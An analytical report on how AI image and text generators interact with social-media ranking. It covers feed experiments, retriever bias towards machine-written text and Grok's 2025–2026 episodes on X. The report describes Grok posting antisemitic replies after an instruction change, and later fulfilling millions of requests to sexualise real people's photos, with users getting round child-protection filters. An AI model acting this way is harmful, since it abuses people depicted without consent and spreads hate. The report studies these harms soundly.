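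The median post on the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 on the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment rose from 42% to 52% and political activists from 22% to 27%. These figures show that the algorithm concentrates attention on posts that many people already like, though not how much it lifts any one post, because popularity is partly a result of the ranking. The algorithm would probably help a generated fake that becomes popular early, but not an obscure one.

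Gauthier and colleagues also found that, among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change party loyalty or affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposing parties). Turning off the algorithmic feed did not change the political views of the 76% who already used it.

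One likely reason is that people on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. The chronological feeds of people whom the experiment moved onto the algorithm later contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Another possible reason is that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed react differently. If following explains the result, lowering the rank of harmful posts would do less for users who already follow the accounts that post them.

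It also helps to explain earlier null results. In 2020, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Most of those users had presumably already used the algorithmic feed for years.

### Reordering only some of the posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and used a language model to score the political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed.

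The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The feed was unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91% compared with a control group. These participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and participants ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

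In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness shifted by about four to five points out of 100. A survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change measurably, although a study of this size could miss small drops.

The largest such experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible sources. Together they reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would barely change the average person's position in the population.

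Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform-wide change might have larger effects.

A recommender can also amplify small changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of a treated user's recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and some of the effect on engagement lasted several weeks. The recommender had adapted to the intervention. An operator that promotes a few generated posts to advertise a new tool might therefore change its users' feeds more than it intended.

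The evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe. With intimate fakes, each additional viewer can add to the victim's injury, whether or not anyone's opinions change. But these studies measured anger, partisan hostility and political views, and none compared how many people see sexualised fakes, or any other generated images, under the two kinds of feed.

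### Source bias

A ranker could also favour generated material because of how it reads or looks. Some search and ranking models tend to place machine-made items above human-made items with the same meaning, which is called source bias. Most of the evidence concerns retrievers, which pick the passages in a large collection that best match a query. The first stage of a feed does a similar job when it selects candidate posts.

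To test for source bias, researchers have a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then mix the two versions and check which a retriever ranks higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They measured bias by subtracting the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher ranks.

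The five retrievers trained on passages labelled as relevant to a query all ranked machine-written text higher on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.34, with a median of about 0.08. At the median gap, machine-written text takes 54% of the weighted places and human text 46%, and at the largest gap machine-written text takes 67%.

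The bias depends on training. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one of them, SimCSE, placed human text higher on 13 of the 14 datasets. After Huang and colleagues trained SimCSE on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of queries and labelled passages, it placed machine-written text higher on 13 datasets, and the two kinds of text tied on the other.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) report a similar reversal in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever scored 27.7 at ranking the correct human-written passage first and 22.7 at ranking the machine-written version first. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 and 31.0. Training on human text from the same subject area had inconsistent effects, but training on machine-written text made the retriever strongly favour such text. This last case is closest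 to a platform that both generates and recommends posts, because its ranker may learn from a feed full of generated posts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for a language model to predict, as machine-written text usually is. Xion and Nejdl tested this with a measure taken from the retrievers themselves and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance would. Huang and colleagues did find a link between low perplexity and high scores, but it was very weak, with correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-passage pairs.

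The researchers attribute the bias to the training data, where passages labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest. The retriever learns to favour these features as well as relevance, and machine-written text tends to have them too. The researchers reduced the bias by balancing the features in the training examples and by removing the part of the retriever's internal representation that tracks them.

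Images and video matter more for products like Grok and Sora. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that models that match pictures to text tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones, even when the generated images fit the query no better. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found the same tendency in models that search for videos.

All of these experiments used fixed test collections rather than live feeds. A feed has no query, and X's ranker learns mainly from who engaged with what. The closest live evidence is the title experiment. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a video would have had a human-written title anyway, access to the AI tool cut its watches by 37.9%. Titles that people had heavily revised did better than purely human or purely machine-written ones. The estimate depends on inferring which people would have written a title without the tool, and a title is only a small part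 of a video. Still, if the recommender had a strong general preference for machine-written text, access to the tool should have increased watches.

A small bias could still grow if a recommender keeps retraining on its own results. The 2025 review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites one study that documents this for recommenders that learn from AI-generated content. According to the review, researchers usually test remedies on a single round of training, and some remedies work at first but fail after many rounds.

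### Simulated social networks

Simulations let researchers switch any stage on or off, repeat the loop hundreds of times and include harmful material without exposing anyone to it. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates a dating discussion site with 200 users, half simulated humans and half bots posing as humans. The bots post cynical complaints about dating, and the humans post cheerful or neutral remarks. Threads with more replies appear more often, so a thread with nine replies has about 3.3 times the weight of a thread with one. The experiment replaces one of the four threads in a user's feed with a success story and tests a method for estimating the effect without knowing which users are bots.

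*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) comes closer to studying a product that combines AI tools with feed ranking. It simulates a video platform where some creators get AI advice on what to post, how to caption it and when to publish. The aim is to learn whether the advice raises engagement without concentrating attention on fewer creators or making trends unstable.

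Such simulations are weaker evidence because their designers supply much of the behaviour. In the dating simulation, the designers decided that bots would be gloomy and humans cheerful, and software wrote the posts of both. A simulation of Grok would have the same problem with c, the share of viewers who copy what they see. If a language model played a user, its rate of copying would reflect its instructions and training, and would be poor evidence of what a teenager does after seeing a classmate's edited photo.

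Simulations can also rely on rough substitutes for missing data. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to a chronological feed without data on whom users follow, so it assumes that they follow every account they engaged with in the previous period.

A better approach is to measure each link separately and then simulate them together. Törnberg and colleagues did this in their study of politically sorted AI models, arguing that no one-shot experiment can observe repeated cycles of choice, feedback and retraining. They took the strength of users' preferences from an earlier experiment, in which 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. They took the models' response to feedback from their own training experiments. In the simulation, small initial differences between models grew as each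 model attracted a different audience.

The result still depends on the input numbers. With gentler training, the two copies of a model disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions, well below the figures from the main experiments. No one has comparable measurements for copying on X.

### What an experiment on both would need

No published experiment appears to vary both the generator and the ranking. Zhang and colleagues come nearest. They varied a generator inside a working recommender, but the recommender's rules were the same for everyone. To measure the effect of coupling, an experiment needs four groups. In two of them, the generator would return its images privately and leave users to post them, and in the other two it would post them automatically. One group in each pair would have a chronological feed and the other a ranked one. All four would have the same filter, so that differences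 in refusals could not affect the comparison.

Suppose the experiment produced these invented figures for views of harmful images per 1,000 users:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator returns images privately | 10 | 30 |
| Generator posts images automatically | 20 | 100 |

An experiment on the tool alone, with a chronological feed, would find that automatic posting doubles the views. An experiment on ranking alone, with private images, would find that ranking triples them. If the two effects simply multiplied, the coupled product would get 60 views. The other 40 of its 100 views would be a sign of an effect that appears only when the two are combined, such as viewers copying one another or a ranker that favours generated posts.

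The experiment would have to assign whole communities to each condition. If it assigned individuals, people in the private condition would still see images made by people in the public one and might copy them, which would make the difference between conditions look smaller than it is. The experiment should also include people who have never used the feature, because Gauthier and colleagues found effects when they turned an algorithm on but none when they turned it off. It would have to last long enough for the ranker to retrain on the new posts, and it should count requests and outputs as well as views.

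Outside researchers could do parts of this, such as hiding Grok's edited images from some participants, with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. But in Fontana and colleagues' data, people who obtain intimate images are so rare among Grok's users that even a sample as large as Stray and colleagues' might contain hardly any.

The platforms have far larger samples. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a company experiment that covered 5% of all accounts worldwide and kept a fifth of them on a chronological timeline. An operator could run the four-group version ethically by removing features at random from the existing product. Some communities would get private results or a chronological feed for a few months, and nobody would face more risk than they do now.

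## Harmful output from Grok's public replies on X, 2025 and 2026

X has published no experiment of that kind, so outsiders have had to learn what they can from two periods when Grok's public replies included seriously harmful content, first text in July 2025 and then images from late December 2025. Both times, Grok was working from material that X's users had posted.

### The July 2025 replies

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised at the end of that week and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

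xAI traced the failure to an update it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back some discarded instructions about how Grok should read and answer users' posts. xAI then ran tests to find out which instructions did the damage, and settled on three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post. The last told it to answer as a human would and "keep it engaging".

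xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its usual principles and to adopt any leaning users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. Grok would add a hostile post to a hostile thread, which gave it more hostility to imitate the next time someone tagged it there. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

Grok read the thread as part of each request, so strangers' posts could change its answers within minutes. This kind of loop doesn't require anyone to retrain a model or copy what they see. Someone who asked a neutral question in a hateful thread could get a hateful reply. A private chatbot can also echo its user, but it usually has only that user's words to echo, and nobody else sees the answer.

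xAI's explanation is plausible, and only the company could run those tests. It leaves some things out, though. xAI blamed the instructions and not the language model underneath, yet a model that firmly refused to praise Hitler would hardly start because of an order to match the tone of a thread. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted. And nobody has published a count of the replies, so the episode is good evidence that the mechanism exists but not of how much harm it does.

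While it was still deleting posts, xAI announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). By its own description, the company was already running pre-publication checks on Grok's public text several months before the image surge.

### How the image surge unfolded

The harmful images also began with other people's posts. By April 2025, X's phone app let users edit a picture in anyone's post, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). At one point that year, users asked Grok in public replies to undress people in photos, and it did. It began to refuse after press coverage, Digital Camera World reports. By the end of December it was fulfilling such requests in bulk, and nobody outside the company knows when or why it stopped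 refusing.

In late December, X added an "Edit image" button to its website. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a complaint about it from 24 December and a post by Musk promoting it on 25 December. The button was on by default, with no way to opt out, and X did not notify people when others edited their pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of the images starts on 29 December, at least four days after the button appeared.

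A New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), traces the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

In its first official response, on 3 January, X warned users about illegal content and announced no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). On 8 January, or 9 January in some reports, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. It had previously been free up to a daily limit (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026).

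On 14 January, X announced a technical block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying subscribers, DW reported, and X added restrictions by location.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. In the nine days before Musk's posts, the Grok account posted 311,762 images. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

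To estimate how many of the 4.4 million images were sexualised, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

The Center used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The tool classed 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 of them as probably showing children. Scaling up from the sample, the Center estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results.

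Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 65% figure is less than a percentage point either way. The estimate for children is much less certain because it depends on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes the software made in judging age from appearance.

Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European research group AI Forensics. A Google vision model classified 2% of them as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. The Center's study covered a slightly later period and used different definitions, so both figures could be right. Even the lower share, applied to 4.6 million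 images, would mean about 7,000 such images.

The 3 million and 1.8 million estimates differ partly because the Center counted men, women and children, while Conger and colleagues counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women. If that share held for the Center's 3 million, about 2.4 million would show women, so leaving out men would explain roughly half the gap.

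Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study counted as sexual. The Center included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Conger and colleagues describe their figure as conservative, and a model that looks for sexual content might well not flag an ordinary beach picture. Their count also covered two fewer days.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok over one day in early January. TechSpot reported that she classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised. If both figures describe the same day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, far fewer than the average of 20,000 implied by Conger and colleagues' total. Oh may have seen only some of the images.

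| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

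Indicator cites a much lower, deliberately conservative estimate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed. The Center's figures average about 190 sexualised images a minute over its eleven-day period. The two rates cover different sets of images, so quoting either without saying which images it covers could mislead.

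### What the counts leave out

Both large estimates are based on the images alone. The Center did not consider users' prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it could not distinguish an altered photo of a real woman from an invented figure that a user had described in words. Neither study could determine whether the person shown had consented. For example, Musk's bikini picture of himself meets the Center's definition of a sexualised image, although he shared it himself.

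The estimates above also miss some abuse, such as a picture of a fully dressed man as a racist stereotype. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, collected about 1,640 requests for abusive images from a single hour on 7 January. Of the requests aimed at women, 98% were sexualised, compared with 66% of those aimed at men. Many of the requests aimed at men sought to humiliate them, sometimes through an ethnic caricature.

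Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that users mostly used Grok on other people's posts. The figures are only a rough guide to whose pictures people wanted to change, because they cover every kind of request, including fact-checks, and the author of a post isn't always the person in the photo.

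Only 6% of the generated images in Bouchaud's sample showed a public figure whom the vision model recognised. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, though some of the people may have been invented. A large part of the 1.8 to 3 million images were therefore probably non-consensual, but nobody knows how many.

### What the January restrictions changed

Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the days after the limit. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides enough data for a rough estimate. Verified users, most of whom pay X for a subscription, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the total fell by about 78%. It may have fallen less if some free users subscribed, or more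 if verified users were also losing interest.

About half of the images AI Forensics sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. If the total number of images also fell by 78%, the number showing people in minimal clothing fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier level.

Most of the fall in the share came before X announced its technical block on 14 January. X may have quietly tightened its filters in the preceding days. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures, or the publicity may have deterred people. AI Forensics interprets the drop as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place, which is likely but unproven.

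The safeguards had gaps. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two ways users were still getting round the protections for children. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in other close-fitting clothes. On 15 January, 29% of Grok's sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, and some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts had gone.

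The restrictions applied to the Grok account on X but not to the separate Grok app and website, which kept producing sexual images in private. Some of the drop on X may therefore have come from people moving to the app and website. Outsiders can't count the images made there, so they can't tell how much of the drop was a reduction in Grok's total output of such images.

### The rate that remained in February and March

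Fontana and colleagues made the most careful measurement, using data from 19 February to 27 March 2026, a period that began five weeks after the block. At random times each day, their research accounts opened the page that lists Grok's replies, so that the two million conversations they saved would approximate a random sample. The researchers limited themselves to about 3,000 requests a day to avoid burdening the site.

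They then used Qwen3.5, an open-source AI model that can read text and images, to screen the 50,041 conversations with Grok images that they could still retrieve. The model checked whether the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and compared the original picture with Grok's to check whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 58%. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures.

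That gives the 3.05% quoted earlier. The lower figure of 2.94% excludes users who presented themselves as the person shown, but the wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, since users may have permission to request an image of someone else or may lie about being the person shown. The daily share rose above 4% on several days and slightly above 6% on one day, but no single burst accounts for the total.

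#### How reliable the screening was

Three of the researchers independently labelled a test set of 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their agreement was about 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They sometimes disagreed about whether the original and the edit showed the same person. The model caught about 98% of the cases that at least two of them identified, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few.

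The 98% makes that conclusion look more secure than it is. It corresponds to about one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test set. If the model also missed one in a hundred of the 47,398 conversations it left unflagged in the full data, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be about 4% instead of 3%. One miss is far too few to estimate from, so the true rate could be close to 3% or well above 4%. The single reviewer may also have confirmed some cases that others would have rejected.

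#### What people asked for, and of whom

Most users asked Grok to change an existing photo, and few asked for a sexual picture from scratch. Fontana and colleagues sorted the changes into eleven types with the help of a language model. About 60% of the conversations involved making clothing more revealing, 54% involved changing to a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body. Smaller shares involved changing the person's pose, body shape or setting. The ranking barely changed when the researchers counted only the language model's most confident labels.

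Of the confirmed conversations, 85.9% targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 80.9% were feminine-presenting. The researchers checked these labels against human judgement and found them 96% accurate for the number of people and 99.5% accurate for gender presentation.

Fontana and colleagues' breakdown of the targets is much weaker. It classifies 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals, 6.2% as adult content creators and 5.3% as politicians, with the rest in a general category. But the model assigned the right category only 52% of the time, and two human annotators often disagreed with each other. Fontana and colleagues regard the share of private individuals as conservative because some people in the other groups may really be private. The share could also be too high, since a small-time creator can look like a private person. It is safe to say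 that many targets were not famous, but "nearly a quarter" is too precise a figure for private individuals.

No single person was targeted far more often than the others. The two people the model named most often, both entertainers, each appeared in 28 conversations. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

#### Repeat requesters

The 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases. If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45%. This share is smaller because each user's first case would still have happened.

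The real share of repeat requesters is probably higher, because the study only sampled Grok's conversations and a user who appears once may have made other requests outside the sample. For the same reason, the 1,526 cases, or about 41 a day, are a minimum for Grok's public replies.

#### Why 3% can't be compared with 65%

The Center's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the restrictions cut the problem by a factor of twenty. The Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whoever had asked for it, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. An unknown number of the pictures in the Center's 65% would fail the stricter test.

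Fontana and colleagues measured their 3% rate only after the restrictions, so it can't show whether abuse had risen or fallen. But five to ten weeks after X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, and with the feature limited to paying subscribers, Grok was still fulfilling such requests in public every day.

### What set off the surge

X users had been able to tag Grok and get public replies since March 2025, so coupling a generator to a social network can't be what changed at the end of December and set off a fourteenfold rise within nine days. The coupling may have determined how far the surge went.

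The "Edit image" button is one possible cause of the rise in images Grok posted. But it was already public for at least the last six of the nine days that Conger and colleagues use as their baseline, when Grok posted about 35,000 images a day on average. The button also may not have produced the images in the counts, which cover pictures that the Grok account posted. PetaPixel describes Grok as returning the edited picture to the user who asked for it. If that description is right, the button could have contributed only indirectly, by showing people what Grok could do.

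Musk's posts on 31 December fit the timing better, but they probably sped up a rise that had already begun. The Center's total for the eleven days from 29 December is about 4.6 million images, and Conger and colleagues' total for the last nine of those days is a little over 4.4 million. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted something like 130,000 to 220,000 images in total on 29 and 30 December, or at least 65,000 a day, against 26,000 a day or fewer in the week before. The inference is fragile, because the totals may come from different data and a small mismatch in dates could produce the same gap. Still, Digital Camera World describes Musk as joining a trend already under way, and AI Forensics reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December.

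Free access had not changed in December, so it can't explain the timing of the increase, but it probably explains much of its size. Unverified users made 78% of the images before the January limit. This is the clearest evidence about any single factor, but it concerns price rather than coupling, since a free standalone generator would also attract more users than a paid one.

Public replies could have fed the surge if people saw edited pictures and copied the requests. CIR found that more than half of the requests in its one-hour sample used similar or repeated wording, as copying would produce. But CIR collected the sample by keyword search, which was bound to gather similar requests, and a few very active accounts made a substantial share of the requests. People could also have picked up the wording on other sites. The data are consistent with requests prompting further requests, but they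 aren't enough to estimate how many each one prompted.

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that engagement on X had reached a record over four days that month, without mentioning the images. The images may have drawn people who wanted to watch or take part, or engagement may have risen for other reasons.

Grok had refused similar requests earlier in 2025, so the share of harmful requests it fulfilled must have risen before January. It is also unclear when this happened. If it was in late December, the change could account for part of the surge.

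X could settle much of this from its own logs, which presumably record when a user requested each image, whether the request came through the button or a public tag, and whether the user was paying. The logs may also show which edited pictures that user had already seen. According to AI Forensics, the European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026.

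### X's position

X says users are responsible for the illegal content they ask Grok to make. In early January, a spokesperson said that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. X said it removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what they generate. In July 2026, xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

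The company has also promised to prevent abuse. When it announced the January block, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Its latest statement came in November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon sued it under their consumer protection laws. xAI, by then SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

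Some of the evidence supports this view. A small group of users made more than half of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Those requests came after X limited access to paying subscribers, so X should have billing details for most of the people involved, which makes them easier to identify and ban.

AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to misuse Grok during the surge. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing then fell from about half to under a tenth in two weeks, during which X changed who could use the tool and, at some point, what it would do. Falling interest may explain part of the drop, but users alone probably did not determine how much harmful material Grok made. X took eight or nine days after Musk's posts to limit the feature and two weeks to announce the block, and in that time the Grok account posted more than four million images.

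## Comparisons with separate generators and with AI-only video apps

The four million images that Grok posted in early January 2026 added harm only if people would not have made and spread similar images with other tools. Researchers know what those tools cost, how many people visit them and what users post on a few forums, but not how many images the tools produce, so any comparison with Grok is rough.

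### Nudification websites

A nudification site takes a photo of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 easy-to-find sites in July 2024, going through each one much as a new customer would. They uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical, so their results cover what the sites advertised, not what the sites delivered. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to put the person in a sexual scene. Ten required users to have the consent of the person in the photo, but only seven stated this outside the terms of service, and none checked for consent.

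On the 19 sites where software did the work, the cheapest paid plan cost an average of $0.31 per image, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The twentieth used human operators and charged $20. Eight sites would undress a photo for free, but they blurred or watermarked the result until the user paid. Paying means giving card details or cryptocurrency to an anonymous operator, which may deter more people than the low price does. Grok, by contrast, was free up to a daily limit until January 2026.

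The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online abuse, found 181 "nudify" sites in a March 2026 search. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, according to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The busiest site drew more than nine million. The total probably counts someone who visited three sites as three visitors, and many visitors presumably leave without making anything. But it omits at least 36 bots that do the same thing on the messaging app Telegram.

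The industry has probably grown, but earlier counts don't show by how much. The research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023, and ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The newest total covers more than five times as many sites, so some of the increase comes from a wider search.

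Some separate generators come with an audience. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants and a bot that turned a woman's photo into a sexual fake in five to seven seconds. No recommender spread the results, but the generator and a large group of like-minded people were already in one place.

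### Forums where people request and share fakes

Until May 2025, the website MrDeepFakes was the most prominent place to post sexual deepfake videos. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public data in late 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. The site then held 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The median video had 14,300 views and the mean was about 35,000, so a minority drew much larger audiences.

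Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Women made up 95.3% of them, and most were actors, musicians or other performers. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but 14% of these people fell far short of its thresholds for fame. Buyers could also commission videos, and the average price in the 58 posts that mentioned one was $87.50.

On MrDeepFakes, a fake of a famous woman could reach a mass audience even though its maker had to use separate software and upload the result. But the views there built up over as much as five years, and the audience had come to the site to watch deepfakes. A recommender can show a fake to people who were not looking for one, including people who know the target.

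Fakes of ordinary people circulate differently. On the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, users post someone's photo and ask others to turn it into sexual material. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from this board from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 fakes, about a third of them videos. People who were not celebrities accounted for 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of the difference arises because the earlier studies looked mainly at places that favoured celebrities. The software that sorted celebrities from others was right on only 88 of 100 test images, so the finding that most targets were not celebrities is less certain.

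Users made 16,876 requests on the board during those weeks, and volunteers fulfilled 22.6% of them. The real share is probably higher, because Cui and colleagues matched requests to results by face recognition, which fails on unclear faces. Even so, most requests went unfulfilled. A forum depends on a few people with the skills and hardware to make fakes, whereas a nudification site accepts almost every request. Sixty-one regular providers with recognisable usernames posted about a fifth of all the fakes, and one of them posted 780.

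Requests on the 4chan board peaked when its most prolific provider opened new threads. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which people who see requests fulfilled make their own. New threads may also have raised requests simply by giving people somewhere to ask. Still, this is one of the few signs from outside X that fulfilling requests in public attracts more of them, and it comes from a site with no recommender that predicts engagement. Exposure was limited, however. Fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, though fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads.

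People with less technical skill tend to gather on Reddit. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), which covers June to November 2025, found links there to 54 commercial nudification apps.

### What happened when the largest site closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, the website MrDeepFakes shut down. According to a notice on its homepage, it closed because it had lost a critical service provider (WUSF, 2025).

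In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on 4chan and two unnamed sites. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a weighted mix that had followed a similar trend to the deepfake section before the vote. They used that mix to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed if nothing had happened, a method called synthetic control.

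Compared with the estimate, weekly posts rose by about 3,300 on the 4chan board, by 737 in the deepfake section of one unnamed site and by 103 in the AI section of the other. The deepfake section also gained 111 newly active contributors a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads on the 4chan board, 86% opened with a request for an AI fake of someone.

The study is good evidence that the closure and the law did not reduce activity elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. On one site the increase began in March, before the vote, and 4chan had just returned from an 11-day outage. AI tools also improved during 2025, which would have raised activity in sections devoted to AI fakes relative to other pornography whatever Congress did. The study's data end in September 2025, before the authorities had made much use of the new law. In June 2026, they seized the domains of two deepfake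 sites under it, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

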